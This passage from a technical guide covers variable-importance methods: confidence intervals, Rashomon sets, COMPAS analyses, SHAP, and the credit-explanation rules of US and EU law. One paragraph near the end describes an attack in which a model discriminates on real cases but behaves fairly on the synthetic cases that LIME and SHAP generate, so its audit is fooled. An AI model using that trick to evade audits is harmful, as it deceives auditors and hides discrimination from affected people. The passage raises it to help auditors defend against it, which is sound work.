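
### Building a confidence interval

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and wants an interval for each refitting score. For flexible models, Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which relies on cross-validation:

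1. Cross-validate models with and without the variable, for example with five groups of patients.
2. For each patient, subtract the test loss with the variable from the test loss without it.
3. Average the differences. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

If age, the biomarker and the noise are normally distributed and the models are close to the best possible, the results would typically look like this.

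| Variable | Importance | Standard deviation of the differences | 95% interval with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 to 3.6 |
| Biomarker | 3.2 | 12.5 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Unit | 3.2 | 10.1 | 2.6 to 3.8 |

The biomarker's interval is almost twice as wide as age's, because its importance comes from fewer patients with larger differences. In a real sample the three estimates would almost never tie, and their order would be due to chance.

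In Williamson and colleagues' simulations, skipping cross-fitting did little harm with simple models that matched the data. With random forests or a combination of several algorithms, the coverage of intervals computed without cross-fitting did not approach 95% as the samples grew.

An interval for a learner must also account for differences between training samples. The analyst can retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, but the subsets overlap, so the scores vary less than they would with new patients. Burk and colleagues' software uses a corrected t-test, which enlarges the standard error. With 25 subsets that each contain 90% of the cases, a setting they cite as recommended, the correction nearly doubles the standard error. The interval still applies to only one training procedure, and other procedures may produce equally accurate models that rely on different variables.

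### The difficulty at zero importance

The usual interval fails when a variable has no importance, which is the case that matters most for deciding whether a variable is important at all. Suppose the hospital adds each patient's bed number, which is irrelevant. The best predictors with and without it are identical, so as the sample grows, the differences for individual patients shrink towards zero, and so does the standard error. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error then depends on which shrinks faster, and the normal curve no longer describes it.

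Williamson and colleagues solve this with sample splitting. They measure the loss of the full model on one half of the patients and the loss of the model without the variable on the other half. Because the two halves contain different patients, chance differences between them keep the standard error from vanishing. Cross-fitting serves a different purpose, which is to allow flexible models, and an analyst can combine it with sample splitting by cross-fitting within each half.

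Splitting makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 patients, the standard error for the bed number is about 0.09, so an estimate has to exceed 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The test would usually miss a variable with a true importance of 0.05. For age, splitting raises the standard error from 0.20 to 0.30. This loss of precision is unnecessary if the analyst already knows that age matters and only wants to know how much.

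In a large enough sample, even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant, so Williamson and colleagues let the analyst test whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold β. If a blood test is worth its cost only when it lowers the squared error by at least 0.5, the hospital should set β to 0.5 instead of 0.

Retraining a neural network can take a lot of computation. In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) approximate the retrained network with a penalised logistic regression built from the original network's gradients. They prove that, under their assumptions, the approximation error is small enough for Williamson and colleagues' theory to apply.

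Other tests don't need large-sample approximations or a measure of loss. *AICO* describes a test with exact p-values and intervals at any sample size. Another test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both the outcome and the variable from the other variables, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. Zheng and Raskutti find that tests of this type generally detect associations better than refitting does, under suitable conditions. But the basic version would miss the hospital's intensive care unit, because being there raises the expected outcome for some patients and lowers it for others, and these effects cancel on average.

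### Testing many variables

Testing many variables or searching many subgroups produces some false positives by chance. Zhao and Williamson did not adjust their 90% HIV-1 intervals for this, so an irrelevant group of variables has about a 5% chance of an interval entirely above zero. With 14 irrelevant and independent groups, the chance of at least one such interval would be 51%. The real groups overlap, so the exact figure would differ, but a group whose interval only just excludes zero is weak evidence.

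One of the two ways Burk and colleagues describe to correct for multiple tests is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive. The simplest method divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 13 groups, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.0038. The five leading groups in Williamson and colleagues' HIV-1 analysis still pass, with p-values below 0.00001. This strict correction suits a study that has to confirm a finding.

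For exploration, it is often enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the variables declared important. With a limit of 5%, one in 20 of these variables may be a false positive on average. At this limit, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and declares the variables up to that point important. Importance tests often depend on each other because the variables overlap. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any form of dependence. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts Williamson and colleagues' theory to this kind of selection.

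### Confidence intervals for Shapley values and SHAP

Williamson and Feng extend the population approach to Shapley shares of predictive performance. They sample sets of variables at random, and about as many sets as there are patients is enough. Their intervals account for error from the limited number of both patients and sets. SAGE's intervals reflect only how precisely the algorithm has approximated the scores. Burk and colleagues leave SAGE's intervals out of their inference tools because the coverage of those intervals is unclear.

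Average absolute SHAP values are more common, but they usually come without any interval. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, provide one for

θₚ = E[|φⱼ(X)|ᵖ],

where φⱼ(X) is variable j's SHAP value for a random case, calculated with marginal removal. With p = 1 this is the mean absolute SHAP value, and with p = 2 the mean squared one. They calculate φⱼ from the best possible predictor instead of a fitted model, so the target is a property of the population. In the hospital, the mean squared values are 2.72 for age, 1.28 for the biomarker and 0.8 for the unit.

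Averaging the SHAP values of a fitted model gives an estimate that is too sensitive to errors in the model. If all of the hospital's predictions are 10% too large, every SHAP value is also 10% too large, and age's mean squared value rises by 21%, from 2.72 to 3.29. If the models with and without age both have this error, age's refitting score changes by only 1%, from 3.2 to 3.17, because refitting compares predictors that minimise the loss, and a small error close to a minimum hardly changes the loss. This does not apply to SHAP values, so an ordinary confidence interval around their average would be valid only if the model improved faster than any realistic method allows.

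Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections to the average, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the predictor. They calculate the result over pairs of patients because marginal removal combines the values of two cases. With these corrections, the SHAP estimates and the predictor need to improve only at slower, more realistic rates.

The mean absolute value needs a further step because the corrections require a smooth function, and the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with |φ| × tanh(β|φ|), which is smooth at zero and almost equal to |φ| elsewhere. The analyst increases β as the sample grows to bring the curve closer to |φ|, but slowly enough that the estimates become accurate enough before the curve gets too sharp at zero.

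Irrelevant variables are a problem here too, because their SHAP values are zero for everyone and the estimated standard error shrinks to zero. Whitehouse and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but sometimes makes it wider than necessary. Their theory also requires that any combination of values drawn from two cases could occur in the population. Data that include both gender and pregnancy don't meet this requirement, so the interval would not be reliable for them.

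### Why an association is not a cause

Gan and colleagues motivate their method with intensive-care records and suggest that finding the variables that predict bad outcomes could prompt changes in treatment. A confidence interval can't justify such a change, because it measures only how precisely an association has been estimated.

The hospital's biomarker might have an importance of 3.2 because it harms patients, because the illness produces it, or because an infection causes both. All three explanations can fit the same records equally well, and the interval around 3.2 would be the same under each. A drug that lowers the biomarker would help only if the first explanation were true. Ewald and colleagues make the same point about symptoms, which are associated with a disease even though treating them does not affect it.

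A variable can also cause the outcome and have a refitting score of zero. For example, a drug that helps patients only by lowering the biomarker adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the biomarker. A variable that neither causes the outcome nor results from it can still have positive importance. Suppose infections and injuries occur independently but both raise the biomarker. Knowing whether a patient is injured then helps predict infection from a high biomarker, because an injury would explain the high reading.

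Williamson and colleagues' framework applies to one kind of causal question if V is the average outcome patients would have under a rule for assigning treatment. A variable's importance is then how much worse patients would do on average if the best rule could not use it. Estimating this from records requires assumptions about how doctors chose the treatments, and the result concerns the effect of the treatment, not of changing the variable.

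For HIV-1, the importance scores show that viruses with certain amino acids at the CD4 binding sites tend to resist the antibody, but related viruses share many other features that might be responsible. Williamson and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence, laboratory experiments in which substituting amino acids at those sites changed the virus's sensitivity to the antibody.

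## Checking whether equally good models agree

A confidence interval around one model's importance score does not show whether another, equally accurate model would give a different score. For example, the hospital's two blood tests for the same biomarker have a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome depends on the old test. The four models below all use the formula 2 × age for ward patients and differ only in their formula for intensive care patients.

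| Formula in intensive care | Loss | Reliance on old test | Reliance on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × old | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 × old + 2 × new | 1.02 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.96 × new | 1.06 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 9 × old − 5 × new | 1.10 | 30.3 | 10.0 |

Reliance here is model reliance (MR), the loss after shuffling a variable divided by the loss before, so a value of 1 means shuffling does not change the loss. The first and third models are almost equally accurate, but each relies on a test that the other does not use. An analyst who fitted only one of them might tell the hospital that one test was essential and the other useless.

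### The range of reliance across good models

Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues turn it into a measurement by considering all the good models together. The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class F whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model:

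R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }.

Model class reliance is the range of model reliance over this set:

[ lowest MR(f), highest MR(f) ], for all f in R(ε).

If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies on it much, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A wide range that starts at 1 means the variable's importance depends on which good model the analyst has.

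Suppose the hospital's class contains every formula for intensive care of the form a × old + b × new, and the tolerance ε is 0.1. The old test's range is then about 1 to 30, and the new test's is about 1 to 10. The upper ends come from formulas such as 9 × old − 5 × new, whose two large terms nearly cancel for real patients but not once a test's values are shuffled. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional-permutation version, which shrinks the old test's range to about 1 to 1.3.

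### How to find the two ends

Analysts can't check every model in a continuous class, so Fisher and colleagues look for bounds that every good model must obey. Minimising the ratio directly is hard, but minimising a weighted sum of its two parts is often easier:

γ × loss before shuffling + loss after shuffling.

Suppose that with γ = 1 the smallest possible sum in the class is 5. A model with a loss of 1.1 before shuffling must then have a loss of at least 3.9 afterwards, so its reliance is at least 3.9 / 1.1, or about 3.5. Models with a lower original loss must have a higher reliance. A binary search over γ finds the tightest such lower bound. A similar search, with a negative weight on the shuffled loss, finds the upper bound.

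The difficulty depends on the class of models. For linear models with squared error, with or without a limit on the size of the coefficients, each step is a standard quadratic problem that a computer can solve exactly. Kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to a list of reference cases, leads to the same kind of problem but takes more computation. For many other classes, finding the lower end of the range is no harder than ordinary training on a larger, reweighted data set, but finding the upper end may be intractable. Fisher and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem.

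### How much COMPAS relies on race and sex

Fisher and colleagues developed the method partly to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret but whose scores are public for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used the records of 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian, because there were few defendants in the other categories. Their models predicted a defendant's COMPAS score for violent recidivism, not whether the defendant would be re-arrested.

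Fisher and colleagues split the five variables in the data into two groups. They called age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible", but did not intend the labels to be legally precise. They used 500 defendants to define a class of kernel regressions and train a reference model, and set the tolerance to a tenth of the training procedure's cross-validated squared error. They then used the other 2,873 defendants to measure how much models relied on each group, shuffling the variables in a group together.

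| Measure | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after retraining without the group, as a ratio | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over all good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models therefore ignore race and sex, and shuffling those two variables raises a good model's loss by at most 56%. Retraining without them slightly improved accuracy on the held-out defendants. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the scores, possibly none, and matter less than the other three variables. The ranges of reliance for the two groups of variables do not overlap, although their 95% intervals do, between 1.62 and 1.73. The upper figure of 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, good or bad, so COMPAS could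 rely on age, priors and the felony charge more heavily than any model in the class does.

Applying these ranges to COMPAS requires assuming that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. COMPAS itself need not belong to the class. Read literally, the assumption involves a ratio that is undefined for COMPAS, which would predict its own scores with zero loss. The assumption makes more sense if it refers to the best possible prediction of the scores from the five recorded variables. If COMPAS used a defendant's neighbourhood, for example, that prediction might use race as a substitute.

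Nobody can check the assumption without seeing inside COMPAS, but Fisher and colleagues simulated what happens when it fails. They fitted linear models to outcomes that followed increasingly curved relationships. Their 95% intervals contained the true reliance until the curvature became severe, and then missed it too often, largely because no good linear model had the same reliance as the true process. More data generally made the errors worse by narrowing the intervals around the wrong values. Intervals from ordinary linear regression were two to four times narrower and began to fail at moderate curvature.

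The range of 1.00 to 1.56 does not limit how much COMPAS scores differ between racial groups, because other variables can act as proxies for race. Shuffling race leaves each defendant's prior offences unchanged. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the number of priors partly reflects race, and a model can pick up that difference even though priors are in the admissible group.

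### Importance clouds

Separate ranges can mislead when variables can replace each other. In the hospital example, every good model uses at least one of the two blood tests, because predicting without either would add 3.2 to the loss. But each test's range starts at about 1, because a good model can use the other test instead.

In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) keep this information by recording how important each variable is to each good model. Each model becomes a point with one coordinate per variable, and the points form the cloud. Two-dimensional plots show how the importance of one variable changes with that of another. For the two blood tests with positive coefficients, the plot would slope downwards, since a model that relies less on one test has to rely more on the other.

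Dong and Rudin were responding in part to the news organisation ProPublica, which had fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. ProPublica found that the model used race and concluded that COMPAS must depend on race or its proxies. Dong and Rudin objected that another model might fit the scores equally well without race. In their own experiment, they predicted recidivism within two years for 7,214 Broward County defendants, using six yes-or-no variables.

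Among good logistic regressions, reliance on having a prior offence reached about 1.13, and reliance on race reached about 1.05. Some good models ignored priors, and some ignored race. When reliance on race was near its maximum, reliance on priors was only about 1.03 to 1.08, and the models that relied most on priors relied less on race. Decision trees showed the same trade-off, but gender mattered more than age in the trees and less than age in the logistic regressions.

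A cloud can also help an analyst choose a model. In a survey about coffee-shop coupons, respondents had to imagine whether they had somewhere urgent to go, and Dong and Rudin suggest that an analyst might distrust their answers. The most accurate logistic regression had a reliance of 1.10 on this variable. Another model had a reliance of only 1.06, but its loss was about 3% higher and it relied slightly more on several other variables. No good model had a reliance below 1.06, so a model that ignored the variable would have lost more accuracy than the tolerance allowed.

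### When the set itself is unstable

The Rashomon set can change drastically from one small sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples (random resamples with replacement) from one data set of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees per resample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured importance as a difference in loss, so zero meant no reliance. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 over the good trees in one resample, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first resample that good models can do without the variable, but from the second that they all need it.

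Their remedy is to average over resamples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find its Rashomon set.
2. Compute the variable's importance to every model in the set.
3. For each possible importance k, record the share of models whose importance is at most k.
4. Repeat for many bootstrap samples and average the shares.

The result is the Rashomon Importance Distribution, or RID:

RIDⱼ(k) = average over resamples of [ number of good models with importance ≤ k / number of good models ].

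Estimating this average to within 0.05 at a given k with 95% confidence takes 738 resamples. In tests on four simulated processes, RID and four of the competing methods separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones. Of these five, only RID also produced intervals that reliably contained the true importance, with a success rate of 95%.

Donnelly and colleagues applied RID to 14,614 cells from two donors with HIV, using 100 variables, to look for genes that predict high levels of the virus's RNA. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier work had linked to HIV, ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. Yet in 96.2% of the resamples, the range of its importance across the good models included zero. Both results can hold because most good trees can use a gene even if a few do without it. The finding shows only that good models commonly use the gene, although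 Donnelly and colleagues treat it as evidence that good models need the gene. Because there are only two donors, resampling cells also can't show how much the result would vary between people.

The percentage also depends on how one counts models. RID gives every good tree in a resample equal weight, so a hundred trees that differ only in a minor split count a hundred times. The percentage is a share of models, not the probability that the gene matters.

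### Faster ways to find good models

Computing a range requires only the two extreme models, but a cloud or a RID requires the whole set or a representative part of it. Listing the good decision trees is hard because there are so many possible trees. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 8 × 10¹⁸ trees up to four splits deep. TreeFARMS, the first program to list all the good sparse trees, appeared in 2022. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) introduced a method that lists them from best to worst, so the analyst can stop after any number of trees.

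*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster algorithm that is not guaranteed to find every good tree. Before exploring a split, the algorithm quickly builds a reasonable tree below it, and abandons the split if that tree's loss exceeds the limit. On a version of the COMPAS data with 44 yes-or-no variables, it took 0.09 seconds, compared with 7 for SORTeD and 65 for TreeFARMS. On customer data with 472 variables, it took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took more than 34 hours. It found over 98% of the good trees on average in the cases where Heile and colleagues could compare its output with the complete set. That is probably enough for a RID, but a range is more sensitive because a single missing tree could be the one with the lowest reliance.

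For neural networks, finding the exact set is still generally intractable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) instead uses an "empirical Rashomon set", which contains only the good models that the chosen training procedures produced. Any disagreement among these networks about a variable is also a disagreement within the full set. But the full set may contain disagreement even when these networks agree, because the procedures may not have produced the networks that would disagree.

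### Are the tolerance and the model class arbitrary?

One objection is that analysts can get the range they want by changing the tolerance or the model class. In the hospital example, the lowest reliance on the old test is about 1 at a tolerance of 0.1, which makes the test look dispensable. Lowering the tolerance to 0.05 raises the lowest reliance to 1.09, and lowering it to 0.01 raises it to 3.3, so that every good model depends on the test. Allowing only positive coefficients reduces the highest reliance from 30 to 7.9.

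Fixing the choices in advance prevents an analyst from picking a convenient answer. Fisher and colleagues made theirs using separate data, and suggest that the reference model could be a rule already in use, such as an emergency room's flowchart for predicting the severity of injuries. Their method also produces bounds for every tolerance at once, so a report can show where the conclusion changes. If the hospital would accept an extra loss of 0.07 to stop running the old test, the model that uses only the new test would qualify.

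A tolerance can also stand for specific sources of error. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, study how important a variable would be to the best predictor if the analyst could also observe variables missing from the data. Their limit on the loss is the sum of three parts:

- an allowance for the missing variables, which the analyst has to supply
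- an allowance for sampling error
- an allowance for any penalty on complex models.

The sampling allowance is (range of the loss) × √[ln(C/δ) / 2n], where n is the number of cases, C is an upper limit on the number of good models, and δ is the accepted risk of missing one. For a loss of 0 or 1 per case, 10,000 good models and a 10% risk, the allowance is 0.076 with 1,000 cases and 0.024 with 10,000 cases.

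The first part is harder to set. Each value of the missing variables has a formula that applies to it, and the first part must cover the loss from using any one of those formulas for everyone. If the hospital had not recorded patients' units, using the intensive-care formula for everyone would give an average squared error of 17. Predicting zero for everyone has an error of only 7.4, so the set would include a model that uses no variables. The range would then be too wide to be useful, but this is reasonable when such an important variable is missing.

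In data on 10,459 credit applicants, every nearly optimal decision tree relied on a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree was 71% accurate. When trees with 68% accuracy also counted as nearly optimal, the method could no longer rule out a good model that ignored the score. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the score. Their result allows for that possibility, but a bank would still have to find such a feature.

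To show that good predictions don't require a variable, an analyst needs only one good model that ignores it, and searching other model classes can't undo that result. The claim that every good model needs the variable is weaker, because a good model outside the chosen class might not need it. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) makes that claim more convincing by extending the search to several model classes and their settings. Varying only the settings of one training method is not enough, since in a simple regression example from the same paper this reached only part of the Rashomon set.

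### When one deployed model is the subject

An auditor who can run a model that is already in use doesn't need to check whether equally good models agree with it. If the hospital uses the model 4 × old, a faulty old test will harm its predictions, whether or not an equally good model could have used the new test. The relevant figure is that model's reliance of 7.4, not a range from 1 to 30. Likewise, a defendant who wants to know what influenced a particular score needs an explanation of the model that produced it.

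The range matters again if the auditor can't run the model, as with COMPAS, or if the hospital is about to replace it. A retrained model might use the new test, and an audit of the old formula would then no longer apply.

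## Using importance scores to justify decisions about people

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give that person the reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

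Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite as reasons only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must disclose the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

These requirements determine some of the choices behind an importance score. The lender needs the local, descriptive importance of each variable to the model that made the decision. Conditional removal is risky here because it could lead the lender to report a factor that the system did not score.

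### Two comparison groups, two main reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. The CFPB accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. In the two named methods, the creditor compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. The average comes from applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score in one method, and from all applicants in the other.

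Suppose a lender gives points for income and credit history and approves anyone who has at least 64 in total. An applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for history.

| | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 2 | 8 | 10 |

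A lender may explain a refusal by comparing the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. This choice can change the main reason given for the same applicant and model, for example from income to credit history.

Because this model adds up separate points for each factor, the shortfalls are also the SHAP values calculated by marginal removal, with the sign reversed. The two methods in the commentary differ only in the reference population.

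If a scorecard had only two factors, the lender could name both, and their order would hardly matter. But a scorecard may have a dozen, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. The choice of comparison group can then determine which reasons the applicant sees.

The comparison with people who barely passed fits her question better, because she wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. A comparison with the average of all applicants can fail to produce a reason. Someone with exactly the average points, 22 and 38, has a total of 60, and the lender refuses the loan although this person is not below average on anything. Compared with those who barely passed, the same person is 8 points short on income and 3 points ahead on history.

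An opaque model has no table of points, so the lender has to calculate each variable's contribution, and SHAP is an obvious candidate. With SHAP, the analyst should use applicants near the approval threshold as the reference population. A random sample of the training data may be a poor substitute. Lenders usually know the repayment record only of people who got a loan, so the training data may contain no refused applicants and many who passed easily. It is also unclear how a lender would show that SHAP's results are "substantially similar" to those of a method designed for separate points. As a modest check, the lender can run the same SHAP code on an additive scorecard and see whether it reproduces the shortfalls.

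The explanation must also cover the stage that led to the refusal. If a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender has to name the bankruptcy. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors. SHAP values for the model would explain a stage that the applicant had passed.

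### The guidance on algorithms that the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. A second circular, from 2023, dealt with lenders who rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms.

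The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and lists them in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's policy is to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the CFPB thought the circulars were wrong about the law.

Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the regulation requires them to. Under the instructions for the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender can't tick the closest reason if it isn't the actual reason, much as in the second circular. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

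### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The leading European ruling on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to know about automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how the company had assessed her.

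The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that, with the same income, 44 points for history would have been enough. SHAP values don't provide this information, so a lender that sends only a ranked list of them may not have explained its decision sufficiently.

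Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can ask a bank or other organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The bank must give the explanation, and the system's developer must supply the information the bank needs. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except for systems that detect fraud.

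A refused applicant probably can't use the right in Article 86 of the AI Act until 2 December 2027, though the GDPR right already applies. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the sections that the EU postponed in summer 2026. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

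### Why a reason is not advice

US lenders don't have to tell applicants how or why a factor counted against them, so applicants may misread the reasons for a refusal as a list of things to improve. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

In the loan example, income is the main reason when the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose a pay rise this year could add at most 4 points for income, while clearing an overdue debt would add 15 points for history.

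| Change | New total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rise | 54 | Refusal |
| Income raised to the average of those who barely passed | 60 | Refusal |
| Overdue debt cleared | 65 | Approval |

Even if she removed the entire income shortfall, the lender would still refuse the loan. She should clear the debt, although history is the smaller shortfall in this comparison. The comparison with all applicants ranks history first, but neither comparison includes information about the debt. Both methods measure how much she differs from other people, while good advice depends on what she can change, by how much, and how much effort or money that would take.

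A person can't change her birth year or ancestry, but Mase and colleagues note that explanations sometimes have to include them. An analyst looking for advice to give her should keep such variables fixed and test only feasible changes.

Changing one variable may also change another. A better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets her time with her current employer, so the analyst should alter both variables before running the model. The result may no longer hold if the lender retrains the model before she applies again. And because the model has learned associations, a change that raises her score may not make her more likely to repay.

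### When a protected variable scores zero

An auditor can test whether a lender's model uses race by changing each applicant's race and running the model again. If race is not an input, the predictions stay the same and the permutation importance of race is zero. But proxies for race can still make the model's predictions very different between racial groups.

Suppose a model gives every applicant 50 points and adds 10 for a record of paying rent on time. Half of the applicants are in group A and half are in group B. In group A, 80% have such a record, compared with 30% in group B, perhaps because fewer of group B's landlords report payments. The average score is therefore 58 in group A and 53 in group B. An applicant from group B without a rent record scores 50, which is 5.5 points below the overall average of 55.5. The two kinds of SHAP value divide this difference as follows.

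| Method | Group membership | Rent record |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0 | −5.5 |
| Conditional removal | −1.25 | −4.25 |

Conditional removal reveals the link with group membership, but it understates the gap between the groups. Everyone in group A gets +1.25 for group membership and everyone in group B gets −1.25, a difference of 2.5 points, although the groups' average scores differ by 5. The method assigns the other 2.5 points to the rent record because it contains some of the same information. Mase and colleagues cite a warning from Kumar and colleagues that including a proxy in the calculation can make a protected variable look less important than it is. An auditor should therefore also report the plain difference in scores or approval rates between the groups.

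In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, as reported in PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to the COMPAS scores of 5,278 Black and White defendants. Although race was not an input, its importance score was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant. Black defendants' re-arrest rate was 3.5 percentage points lower than the tool predicted, while White defendants' was 5.4 points higher, and cohort Shapley attributed nearly all of both gaps to race. Other researchers found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. Both findings can be true because cohort Shapley attributes importance to race here through variables associated with it. Mase and colleagues caution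 that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

Importance scores also can't determine what a fair model should equalise. Mase and colleagues quote a formula that connects three measures of accuracy:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of a group that is re-arrested, PPV is the share of "high risk" predictions that are correct, and FNR is the share of re-arrested people whom the model missed. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in two groups. If p is 50% in the first group and 40% in the second, their false positive rates are 40% and about 27%. People who are not re-arrested are therefore more likely to be labelled "high risk" if they belong to the first group, whatever importance the model gives to race.

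A dishonest lender could design a model to pass an audit. Mase and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which both create synthetic cases. The model discriminates when it scores real people but not when it scores synthetic ones, so the explanation makes it look fair. An auditor can prevent this deception by working from real applicants and the scores they received.

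A lender's liability for using a proxy depends on which law applies. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Intentional discrimination is still unlawful. The Supreme Court has also interpreted the Fair Housing Act as allowing claims based on effects, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's (2026) account of a lawsuit challenging the new rule. An auditor of a mortgage model therefore still has a legal reason to measure differences between groups, even if every protected variable has zero importance.

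### How people read the scores

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, by observing 11 people and surveying 197. The 11 examined a model that predicted income from data containing deliberate errors. For example, the researchers had set the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as careless handling of missing values might do. This made being exactly 38 look like a strong sign of a high income. The researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' plots showed.

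*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the weight that the model gave to each variable, while others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw the weights of a model with few variables were better at guessing what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a small apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded participants.

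These results are a reason to test explanations on the people who will use them. Putting the comparison into words may also help. "Your income score was 10 points below the average of people who barely passed" is harder to misunderstand than "importance of income: 10".

### What a report of importance must state

Anyone who uses an importance score to support a decision should state:

1. The question the score is meant to answer, such as why a lender refused a loan or what would change the decision.
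2. The model and its version, or the population if the claim is not about one model.
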